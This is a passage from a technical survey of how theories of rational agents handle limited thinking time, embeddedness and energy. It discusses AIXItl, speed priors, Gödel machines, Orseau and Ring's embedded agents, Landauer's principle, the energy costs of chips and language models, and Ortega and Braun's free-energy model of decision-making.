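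A program overestimates its reward if its estimate is ever higher than its true expected reward, calculated with AIXI's weights. Suppose program A estimates 60 and would earn 70, B estimates 40 and would earn 90, and C estimates 95 and would earn 30. C would win if AIXItl simply chose the program with the highest estimate, but C overestimates its reward, so nobody can prove that it never does. AIXItl therefore follows A, which has the next-highest estimate, although B would earn more.

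Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. He acknowledges that this leaves out programs like B, which act well but cannot justify their actions in time. A program may also have to take over halfway through another program's strategy, which is awkward.

AIXItl itself takes on the order of t · 2^l time per cycle. If l is 100 bits, enough for about 12 letters of ordinary text, 2^l is about 10³⁰. If each candidate program takes one second, a single cycle takes about 4 × 10²² years, or three trillion times the age of the universe. The search for proofs takes even longer, roughly 10³⁰⁷ steps for proofs of 1,000 bits, but it runs only once.

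AIXItl exceeds the time limit on the agents it outperforms by a factor of 2^l. This doesn't lower its score, because Hutter's environment waits for each action. In real traffic, a candidate program that brakes within a second would do far better alone than AIXItl, which consults every candidate before acting. Hutter imposes the limit t on the candidates from outside, and the environments they use to estimate their reward don't include the factor 2^l.

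Hutter expects that removing this factor without giving up universality will be very difficult. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, replaces the fixed time limit with models of computation that always terminate, and drops the limit on length. This makes the agent more powerful, but an environment that waits for every computation to terminate may wait even longer.

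### Speed priors

Another way to bring time into the theory is to change the weights on the environments. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first "speed prior" in 2002, which gives less weight to a program the longer it takes to produce the data. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a simpler version, in which a program of ℓ bits that runs for s steps has a weight of

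2^−ℓ / s

Schmidhuber's version equals 2^−2ℓ / s up to a constant factor. The table compares both versions with the Solomonoff prior, which depends only on length, for two programs that explain the same data.

| Program | Solomonoff | Filan and colleagues | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 2³⁰ steps | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁰ |
| 30 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁰ |

The Solomonoff prior gives the short, slow program about a thousand times as much weight as the longer, faster one. Filan and colleagues' prior reverses that ratio, and Schmidhuber's weights the two programs about equally because it penalises length twice.

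Under Filan and colleagues' prior, all the data that no program can compute within a million steps have a combined probability of at most one in a million. If a fast program generates a sequence without any randomness, the number of mistakes a predictor with this prior makes grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But the predictor may be wrong about how fast the world is to compute. Hutter gives the chemistry of biomolecules as an example of an environment that is hard to calculate.

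Speed priors give less weight to environments that are slow to compute, but they don't penalise an agent for its own computing time. Filan and colleagues prove that no program can compute either the original speed prior or their new one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. Their method for computing the new prior takes doubly exponential time. A predictor that assumes the world is quick to compute can therefore still take far too long to predict it.

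### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine accounts for its own running time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. In each cycle, the hardware carries out one elementary operation and advances a clock that the software can read, while the environment also changes. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs.

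The proofs start from axioms about the machine and its surroundings. Some describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, and others give the cost of each instruction, the initial software, the goal and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine switches to new software if it proves that, at some time t₁,

expected utility of switching > expected utility of not switching

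Utility is the total reward from t₁ to the end of the machine's life, taking into account the resources used in computing. If the machine doesn't switch, its old software will keep looking for something better, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than searching further. Checking the proof and preparing the switch also take time, and if the machine can't finish both before t₁, it doesn't switch.

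Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be easy to prove that it should leave now and work out the details later. Another machine expects to run for 100 years and considers spending the first ten building faster hardware. If it earns nothing while building, and afterwards earns in proportion to its speed, the upgrade is worthwhile if the new hardware is more than 11 per cent faster, because 90 × 1.11 is about 100.

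A Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as its program for acting. In an environment where pressing a lever brings a reward, a short proof might show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's long search for proofs and start pressing. AIXItl can't conclude this itself, because its search happens before the first cycle and doesn't reduce its reward.

The machine avoids a regress of decisions about how to decide because it starts with software that it doesn't have to justify, but that software may be impractically slow. The initial search divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their prior probability. If the first useful program consists of 100 binary instructions and has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the search may take about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program alone. The machine could improve its search, but only after the existing search finds a proof that justifies the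 change. It also ignores any change that it cannot prove to be an improvement.

Self-observation also takes time. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts to read part of its memory at step 7,770,000 and obtains a fact about step 7,775,555, because the preliminary checks take 5,555 steps. Some quickly changing parts are unreadable because reading changes them.

### What these agents cannot predict about themselves

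Orseau and Ring claim that neither AIXItl nor the Gödel machine can, even in principle, predict that its environment will change its code or memory, for example when engineers install an update. They add that, as currently defined, neither can predict or control the effects of its actions on the device that runs it. They are clearly right about AIXItl. Its programs run on a tape that the environment can't reach, so no environment it considers contains an event such as a power cut during a computation.

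The claim needs qualifying for the Gödel machine. Orseau and Ring themselves note that outsiders could propose new code to it with a proof that the code is better, though they regard this as a restricted form of outside change. Schmidhuber also allows for hardware that makes random errors, if the axioms give the probabilities of those errors. The machine can also reason about a second computer as an object in its environment that it can build and use.

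But a fixed rule governs how the machine's original hardware works. If someone replaces the processor and the axioms don't cover replacements, the machine will keep proving theorems about the old one. A designer could add axioms about replacements, overheating and power cuts, but would have to foresee each one, as with the battery in Russell and Subramanian's model. Orseau and Ring prefer to have the environment compute the agent.

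In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard proposes that the agent learn such effects from experience. He starts from the problem that an agent with a slow computer can't work out what it would decide with a faster one, because its simulation of the faster computer would run too slowly to keep up with the environment.

For each past action, Hibbard's agent therefore adds up the utility that followed, giving less weight to later utility. It includes these totals in its record of observations and looks for a program that predicts the whole record. It then takes the action with the highest predicted total. If utility rose after the agent added memory, the program may predict that adding more will help, without simulating how the agent would use it.

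This approach can capture delays and damage that nobody wrote into the model, because they lower the totals. But the agent can learn only from changes like those it has already experienced, so it can't learn about power cuts before its first one, which it may not survive. The definition also leaves out the computation needed to find the best program, which grows exponentially with the length of the record. Hibbard accepts that a real agent would have to approximate the definition.

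### Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI can't include itself among its possible environments, because they are all computable and it is not. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation also run into what *Embedded Agency* describes as an infinite loop. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduces an imaginary device that avoids both problems. It answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program can consult the same device. If a program consults the device about its own output and then does the opposite, the device answers at random, so that both outputs are equally likely and neither answer is wrong.

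Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI that can consult such an oracle. Its possible environments include ones that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider it an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. An algorithm can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, so reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, at least in the sense that its answers eventually converge. But Wyeth and Hutter also consider the model seriously limited because it still assumes unbounded computation. They find it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from a faster processor.

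Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It learns to predict its own future actions and plans only one step ahead, assuming that it will then act as predicted. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

Wyeth and Hutter note that Self-AIXI starts by assuming that its policy and its environment are independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that the agent has a model of itself but doesn't consider itself part of the environment. It can therefore learn that it tends to turn left at junctions, but its model can't represent that traffic moves during the ten seconds it takes to decide.

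### Predicting one's own running time

An agent that includes its running time in its model still has to find out what that time is. Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop assumes unlimited memory. With n bits of memory, a deterministic program has only 2^n possible states. If it is still running after 2^n steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. The question is therefore answerable when memory is finite, and Hibbard uses this to argue that limited memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than the limits of logic. For a program with 100 bits of memory, however, finding the answer may take 10³⁰ steps.

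*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) gives a version of Turing's argument for agents with a deadline. Suppose a general method could predict, in just under an hour, what any agent will decide within an hour. Someone could then build an agent that applies the method to itself and does the opposite within the hour, making the prediction wrong. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the agent whose decision it predicts, and Lloyd concludes that simulating one's own decision is less efficient than simply making it.

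Lloyd also makes the stronger claim that nobody can take a short cut through a decision. His proof doesn't establish this for every decision, and he gives a counterexample himself. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the same dish, as his wife knew he would.

Some computations also have shortcuts. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, describes a row of black and white cells in which, at each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of itself and its right-hand neighbour was black. Finding the colour of one cell after 1,024 steps by simulating every step takes 524,800 updates. But it is enough to check the original colours of that cell and the cell 1,024 places to its right, because the final colour is black if exactly one of them was black.

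An agent may find it much easier to predict when it will decide than what it will decide. A chess player who sets an alarm for ten minutes knows how long she will think, but not which move she will choose. Without an alarm, an agent can estimate its running time from similar past computations, as the designer of an anytime algorithm does by measuring the algorithm's performance profile. Hibbard cites a study of chess programs that found an approximate relation between search depth and playing strength, which can be used to predict how well a deeper-searching program will play before anyone builds it. Running time can be hard to predict when tasks vary, and language models, for example, estimate their own working time poorly.

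*Logical Induction* (2016) deals with a more general form of this learning. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a separate process proves more theorems. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against its probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a simple rule generates one program a day. All the programs eventually stop, but the nth takes 2^(2^n) steps, so the tenth needs more than 10³⁰⁰. A logical inductor can't wait for the programs to finish, but a bettor who noticed the pattern could make money for as long as the inductor gave them a probability of stopping well below 1. The inductor therefore learns to assign a probability close to 1 that each day's program will stop, long before anyone could run it to the end.

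If the programs provably never stop, the inductor learns to assign a probability close to 0 to their stopping. Some programs run forever, but this can't be proved. The inductor never completely rules out that such a program will eventually stop, but it learns to assign a very low probability to the program stopping within any computable time limit, such as 2^n steps for the nth program.

An agent could use such probabilities to judge whether an unfinished computation is worth continuing. But the theorems describe only long-run behavior and give no time by which the probabilities become accurate, so an agent with a deadline can't tell whether they are accurate enough yet.

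## Agents that are computed by their environment

A predictor with limited computing power may have to rule out its own existence. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, imagines a version of Solomonoff's predictor that considers only environments needing at most t steps of computation per turn. The predictor has to run these environments to compare them, which takes more than t steps per turn. Any world that contains and computes the predictor must also take more than t steps per turn, so the predictor gives that world a probability of zero. Several theorists have therefore started instead with a world whose own rules run the agent.

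### From a time limit to a world that runs the agent

Orseau and Ring build their framework in three stages, starting with an agent that is outside the environment and can rewrite itself. In each cycle, its program outputs an action and the program it will use in the next cycle, which may be the same program with the latest observation stored in it. The program must do this within a fixed number of computation steps and bits. If it exceeds either limit, a default replaces its output. This combines bounded optimality with AIXI's weighting of all computable environments. But the environment responds only to the agent's actions and can't read or change its program, and the modeller still has to choose the time limit.

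Next, they move the agent's code and memory into the environment, creating what they call a space-embedded agent. The current program proposes the next version of itself, and the environment determines what that version actually is. For example, a robot might propose to keep its program and add a note that a door is locked. If an engineer installs a different program overnight and deletes the note, the robot runs the engineer's version in the morning. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts, because the environment can read its proposals and write anything into its memory. This access also means that no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it no reward and all others full reward.

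A space-embedded agent still uses none of its environment's time or computing power to think. An oracle outside the environment, with unlimited computing power, runs the agent's program and returns the result at once. The agent could lose its memory in a power cut, but it could never run out of time before finishing a calculation.

In the last stage, the environment runs the program too. The space-time embedded agent is a region of the world's state, and it changes by the same rules as everything else. Its value is

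V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

Here h is the history of that region so far, π is a state it might be in next, and hπ is the history with that state added. ρ is the probability that the world produces π after h, u is the utility of a history, and γ is the weight of the current step. The value of a history is therefore an average over all possible next states, in which each state counts for its utility at that step plus the value of what follows. The best agent is the initial state with the highest value:

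π₁* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l bits

The time limit is gone because ρ already determines how far the agent's computation gets in each step. If ρ describes the world correctly and the agent builds itself a faster processor, its later states reflect the extra speed. The limit l on the starting program's length remains because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. Nobody knows anything about the environment at the start, so the programmers might always gain by preparing the agent for one more possibility. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits programmers are willing to use. After the first step, the agent can grow as large as the world allows.

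### A pattern that protects its heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the framework with an agent in a grid world such as Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, some of which form a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting arrangement whose heart survives longest on average.

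Suppose l is 10,000, so the agent starts as a square of 100 by 100 cells. In the Game of Life, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so a glider 40 cells away reaches the heart in 160 steps. If the agent needs 200 steps to calculate the glider's path and block it, the heart is destroyed before the calculation ends, even though the model specifies no deadline. The calculation itself also consists of moving patterns on the same grid, and a stray one may hit the heart.

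Whether it is worthwhile for an agent to calculate the paths of gliders depends on where the gliders start. Suppose one design surrounds the heart with a barrier and survives for 500 steps on average. Another calculates the paths of gliders, and survives for 2,000 steps if the first glider starts far away but only 160 if it starts nearby. If both cases are equally likely, the calculating design survives for 1,080 steps on average and is better. If the first glider starts nearby nine times out of ten, the calculating design averages only 344 steps and the barrier is better.

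The agent need not represent its goal in its cells, because the utility function is part of the definition of value, not of the program. Its boundary need not stay fixed either, so the heart may drift away from its original cells, and the line between agent and environment may soon blur or vanish. Real agents are similarly exposed to changes made by their environment. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that any real-world agent can prevent its environment from modifying it, and he recommends putting significant resources into defence.

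### Why an embedded agent is always smaller than its world

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the world is universal, meaning it can carry out any algorithm, and local, meaning every part follows the same rule and responds only to a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. A cell's next colour depends on the 3 by 3 block of cells centred on it, its colour after two steps on a 5 by 5 block, and its colour after 100 steps on a 201 by 201 block, or 40,401 cells.

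The agent is a finite set of cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside can affect the internal cells during one of the agent's steps only through the input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory, acting in a partly observable environment. The standard loop of percept and action is therefore a special case of their model that holds only while nothing bypasses the input cells.

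They also prove that the agent's capacity is always limited. An agent with ten internal cells, each black or white, has only 1,024 possible arrangements. With an unchanging input, it must return to an earlier arrangement within 1,024 of its steps and then repeat itself, so it can't send a signal exactly once every 2,000 steps. Extra cells raise the limit but never remove it, even though the world is unbounded. The limits here follow from the agent being a finite part of the world, whereas in AIXItl and bounded optimality the modeller imposes them.

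The proof concerns memory, but Lewandowski and colleagues point out that the world may also need several steps to run one step of the agent. If it needs 1,000, the grid changes 1,000 times between an observation and the agent's response. Their main theorems don't use this delay.

To measure how well an agent uses its limited capacity to keep adapting, they define

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

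K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over some future period. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program that can also read the earlier inputs and outputs. Interactivity is the difference between them, so if the lengths are 1,000 and 200 bits, the interactivity is 800 bits. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because a very short program can produce its future. An agent that behaves randomly also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

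Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity rises with capacity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This result concerns agents with that goal; a heart behind a solid barrier, for example, may survive longest without learning anything. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that their broader claim, that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, is speculative.

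No program can calculate K in general, so the experiment used prediction errors instead. It compared the errors of a predictor that kept learning from the agent's behaviour with those of a frozen copy, and the agent was rewarded when learning made a large difference. The agent's only input was its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. With a deep linear network, whose layers only form weighted sums, the agent sustained its interactivity by producing gradually changing waves. With a nonlinear network, its interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network helped a lot, while widening the layers helped only slightly.

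The networks had at most four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues note that instability in their training method may partly explain the difference. The predictor was linear, which may also have favoured the linear network. The experiment had no outside world that could change while the agent computed, so it tests continual learning rather than the effects of thinking time.

### Which computations is the world running?

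In these models, the theorist decides which cells are the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) treats this as a question about the world that the agent can try to answer. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the physical state of the world and the outputs of a set of programs. An operation called the bridge transform derives from each hypothesis which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

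Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if the output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so the probability that the world is not running the program is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, it would provide no evidence that anything was running the program.

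The method works only if the agent is uncertain about the computation's output. An agent that is sure 2 + 2 is 4 can't consider how the world would look if it were 5, so the bridge transform would count the sum as running everywhere. Ordinary probabilities lead to much the same result, so Kosoy and Appel use Knightian uncertainty, in which the agent allows for a range of possibilities without assigning each one a probability.

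An agent can apply the method to its own code and ask on which inputs the world runs it. The theory covers whether a program runs and what it outputs, but has no separate term for how long it takes. The theory also restricts what the agent can want, because the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. A closer look at the world could still reveal that it is. The agent can therefore never count additional computation as a loss. For a selfish agent, this makes death the worst possible outcome, and another copy of itself can never do harm. Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. The two have no settled solution.

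### The designer outside the world

Soares objects that Orseau and Ring's framework requires someone to supply ρ, which already describes what the designer believes about the world. The framework therefore reveals little about how an embedded agent could learn what world it is in. Orseau and Ring concede that we know far too little about ρ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that learning ρ exactly is hopeless, because even a finite universe has far more possible states than there are Planck times (a tiny unit of time used in physics) in a trillion years.

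Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant raise a different objection in *Embedded World-Models*, part of a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that Orseau and Ring define intelligence in terms of a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent can't leave the universe to think about how to think. In the heart example, the designer has to compare 2^10,000 starting patterns, and the formula leaves out the time and energy this would take.

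Orseau and Ring accept that only those who write the initial program exercise genuine choice, and add that these programmers are also part of the environment. This strengthens the objection, because the programmers' search for the best program then also happens inside the environment, which keeps changing while they search. A theorist could treat the programmers as the agent, but would then need a designer for the programmers.

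An embedded agent changes the world by calculating, so when it works out the consequences of its actions, it must also consider the effects of the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring give it no special method for this. They compute the value of each program within the world that runs it and choose the best one, which will account for its own calculation only as far as doing so raises its value. If a program that models its own delays protects the heart for 1,000 steps, and one that ignores them protects it for 1,200, the second is better. This method can rank finished programs, but it doesn't help anyone write them.

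Wyeth and Hutter think the final model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The heart example supports their doubt, because the 160 steps come from the rules of the Game of Life, not from the formula for value. Lewandowski and colleagues make more assumptions, which lets them prove more. Sunehag makes a different assumption, that the system has a fixed boundary, and counts the work done inside it. If a controller program writes prompts for a language model and checks its drafts, that work counts only if the boundary includes the controller. A fixed boundary makes systems comparable, but it rules out the blurred boundaries that Orseau and Ring allow.

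### Should a running agent go on thinking?

Orseau and Ring's formula ranks initial programs, so the choice is made before the agent runs. To decide whether to think for another 50 steps, a running agent would have to compare continuing with stopping. If the world and the agent are both deterministic, only one of these can happen. Soares asks what it means to say that something "would happen" if the part of the world labelled "agent" produced an output that it doesn't in fact produce. The standard model avoids this question by treating the environment as a function that returns a result for every possible action. Embedded agents have no such function, and *Embedded Agency* counts this among the main obstacles to a theory.

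One way forward is to use the agent's uncertainty about itself. Kosoy and Appel require the agent to have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour, so that it can consider different policies. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and takes the action that would make it expect the most utility if it learned it had taken it. Such an agent could check whether it would expect more utility if it learned that it had stopped thinking. But the universal version of this agent relies on reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices also used in reflective AIXI, and has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't need to decide when to stop thinking.

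For agents with limited computing power, the designer can build a stopping rule into the initial program. Suppose the agent detects a glider 40 cells from its heart. It can multiply the distance by four to estimate that the glider will arrive in 160 steps. Simulating the grid usually takes 200 steps, so the simulation would probably finish too late, and the agent should put up a barrier instead. This is the familiar method of estimating the value of a computation from experience. However, the estimate of 200 steps holds only until a glider hits the cells that do the calculating.

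## The energy and the physical side effects of thinking

A calculation in the Game of Life takes up cells and steps, but the grid has no energy to run out of. Real brains and computers need energy to think, and they turn it into heat. Physicists have worked out how little heat a computation could give off in principle, and engineers have measured how much energy computers use in practice. Thinking also has side effects beyond its energy use. The heat can slow the computer down, and other people can notice how long an agent takes to decide.

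### Landauer's principle and reversible computing

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat when it erases information. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The basic laws of physics never merge two states of an isolated system, so the difference between the bit's earlier states must survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of atoms, which is heat.

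Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, calculate the amount for a memory made of one gas molecule in a box. The molecule is in the top half for 0 and the bottom half for 1. To reset the memory, a piston pushes the molecule into the top half. Halving the volume at a constant temperature takes at least this much work, all of which becomes heat:

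kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the result is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) covers laboratory tests of the principle.

A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this heat. An ordinary program constantly discards information. If it adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, nobody can tell afterwards whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. A reversible program saves every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory and then clears the intermediate results by running its steps backwards. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) states that such a program need not take much more time or memory than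 an ordinary version. But the answers still fill up memory, and the computer has to erase them before it can reuse that memory for unrelated work.

Speed also takes energy, even without erasure. Bennett describes machines that move through their computation by random thermal motion, as some enzymes do when they copy DNA into RNA. Without a push, such a machine steps backwards as often as forwards and makes no progress. A push that uses 0.01 kT per step produces a net gain of about one step forward in every 200, and one that uses 0.1 kT produces a net gain of one in 20. Running ten times faster therefore takes ten times the energy per step, and the machine would give off no heat only if it ran infinitely slowly.

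The philosopher Orly Shenker objected that Landauer's principle doesn't apply to deterministic computers, because such a computer passes through a single chain of states and so never merges two of them. Bennett replied that an operation capable of erasing either value gives off the same heat even when the value is already known. In that case the heat is wasted, because there was no uncertainty to remove. A programmer can avoid this waste only by rewriting the program in reversible steps.

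### Why real computers give off more heat

Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, consider Landauer's bound almost useless for analysing real computers, which have to finish on time and can use only certain physical processes. Stochastic thermodynamics, a theory of small systems that change quickly, shows that nearly every such constraint adds heat. For a time limit, the extra heat is at least

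kT · (Σ |p₀(x) − p₁(x)|)² / 2A

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each state x before and after the computation, and A is the average number of jumps between states along the way. For erasing a random bit, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the extra heat is at least kT/2A. A slow erasure that leaves time for 100 jumps may add only 0.005 kT. One that leaves time for two jumps adds at least 0.25 kT, over a third of Landauer's amount.

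Hardware can also be badly matched to its data. Suppose an eraser is ideal for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the bits it receives are 0 nine times out of ten. It still gives off kT ln 2 of heat per bit, although an eraser designed for this data could give off only 47 per cent of that. A computer with a clock repeats the same physical process at every tick while the statistics of its data change, so it can't be well matched all the time.

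In these examples the extra heat is no larger than Landauer's bound, so they don't explain why chips use tens of thousands of times more energy than the bound. Wolpert and colleagues present the theory as a way to find out. They say one likely reason is that digital computers use energy to keep random thermal motion from changing their results. Ribosomes, which read genetic instructions in cells, come within a factor of ten of the bound.

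Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, connect waste with what a system remembers. They consider any system whose state responds to a changing signal and so holds some information about it. Measured in bits, the average energy wasted when the signal changes is

kT ln 2 · (information about the present signal − information about the next one)

Suppose a device stores whether it is raining, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The device holds one bit of information about today's weather but only 0.53 bits about tomorrow's, so it wastes 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy a day. If tomorrow's weather were independent of today's, it would waste the full kT ln 2. A system with a memory can therefore be perfectly efficient only if everything it remembers helps predict what comes next.

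This is only part of the waste, because the system also loses energy as it settles after each change in the signal. In *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, Quenneville and Sivak (2018) found that in simple models useless memory accounts for all the waste only when the signal changes very slowly. Still and colleagues also assume that the system doesn't affect the signal, so their result doesn't cover an agent that acts on what it observes.

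### Chips, brains and language models

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists the energy that modern chips use for basic operations. The last column compares these figures with Landauer's bound at 300 kelvin.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | about 50 million |
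| Accessing one bit in main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | about 1.7 billion |

The calculation erases many bits, so its multiple overstates the inefficiency somewhat. Moving a bit to or from main memory takes over 30 times as much energy as the calculation, so the energy a program uses depends heavily on where it keeps its data.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, which is a convenient figure for comparison. Google reports in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Harder problems take more energy. *Measuring the Inference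 Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that score above 80 per cent on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and found that a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours.

| Task | Watt-hours | Time a brain could run on this energy |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | 43 seconds |
| Free chatbot's reply | 0.6 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Correct AIME answer, lowest | 1.5 | 4.5 minutes |
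| Correct AIME answer, highest | 50 | 2.5 hours |

AIME contestants have an average of 12 minutes per question, in which a brain uses 4 watt-hours. The most efficient models use less energy than that per correct answer, although the AIME figures count only the graphics processors, not the rest of the data centre.

It is less clear how much energy a person saves by not thinking. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes a continuing debate over whether the brain uses more energy when it works harder. Blood sugar stays stable during mental tasks, which suggests that the brain's energy use barely changes. But in animal experiments, glucose falls in particular brain regions during such tasks, and brain scans of people show local rises in activity.

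Experiments with language models usually measure thinking in tokens, but token counts don't reliably indicate energy use. In the AIME study's wider set of benchmarks, the model that wrote more tokens used less energy in 18 to 24 per cent of comparisons between two models. Estimates of energy per token also vary widely. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters, while *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) gives 3 to 4 joules for models of about half that size. Part of the difference comes from how the model is run, including how many requests a processor handles at once. A fixed penalty per token, like the one De Sabbata and colleagues used in training, can therefore represent energy use only for a particular model on a particular system.

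### Ortega and Braun's free energy

Ortega and Braun use thermodynamics to describe how a decision-maker with limited resources chooses. The agent starts with a probability p₀(x) of taking each option x, which represents what it would do without thinking. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p(x), and the agent maximises

Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its starting point, and the resource parameter β determines how much each unit of this change costs. In physics, an expression of the same form gives a system's free energy, the part of its energy that can do useful work. The best probabilities are

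p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a traveller can take route A, worth 3, or route B, worth 1, and would pick either with equal probability if she didn't think.

| β | Probability of A | Expected utility | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.46 | 0.22 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.96 | 0.30 | 2.66 |

With the higher β, she processes over five times as much information, at a quarter of the cost per unit. As β grows without limit, she always takes A, and as it approaches zero, she picks at random. Habit also affects her choice. If she started with a 10 per cent probability of taking A, she would take it 23 per cent of the time when β is 0.5 and 86 per cent when β is 2.

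The parameter β also behaves like a number of samples. In Ortega and Braun's example, an agent draws balls numbered from 1 to 10 from an urn, putting each one back, and keeps the highest number it has seen. More draws make a high number more likely, but each draw adds less than the one before. If each draw costs 0.02, the agent should stop after about 35 draws. To avoid a regress, Ortega and Braun assume that the agent never reasons about its own limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an outside observer uses the formula to describe what it does.

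In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), Ortega and Braun argue that every decision-maker is a physical system and that processing information always involves a physical process. This gives the information cost a tiny physical minimum. For the traveller with β = 2, it is about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which a brain uses in roughly 10⁻²² seconds. They also allow the cost to be measured in dollars, time or any other unit of effort, and β can differ between a molecule, a coin and a train.

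The information cost also depends only on the probabilities before and after deliberation, not on the work in between. An agent might go from complete uncertainty to certainty about whether a 500-digit number is prime by running a long test or by reading the answer on a card. The formula assigns both the same information cost if β is the same. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between information cost and an algorithm's time and memory for future work. Until someone supplies it, their information cost is best understood as a penalty with the same mathematical form as a physical quantity. Trujillo (2019), in *Mental Effort and Information-Processing Costs*, tested the theory on recordings of brain activity, but also treated free energy as a measure of information, not of energy in joules.

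### Heat and shared power

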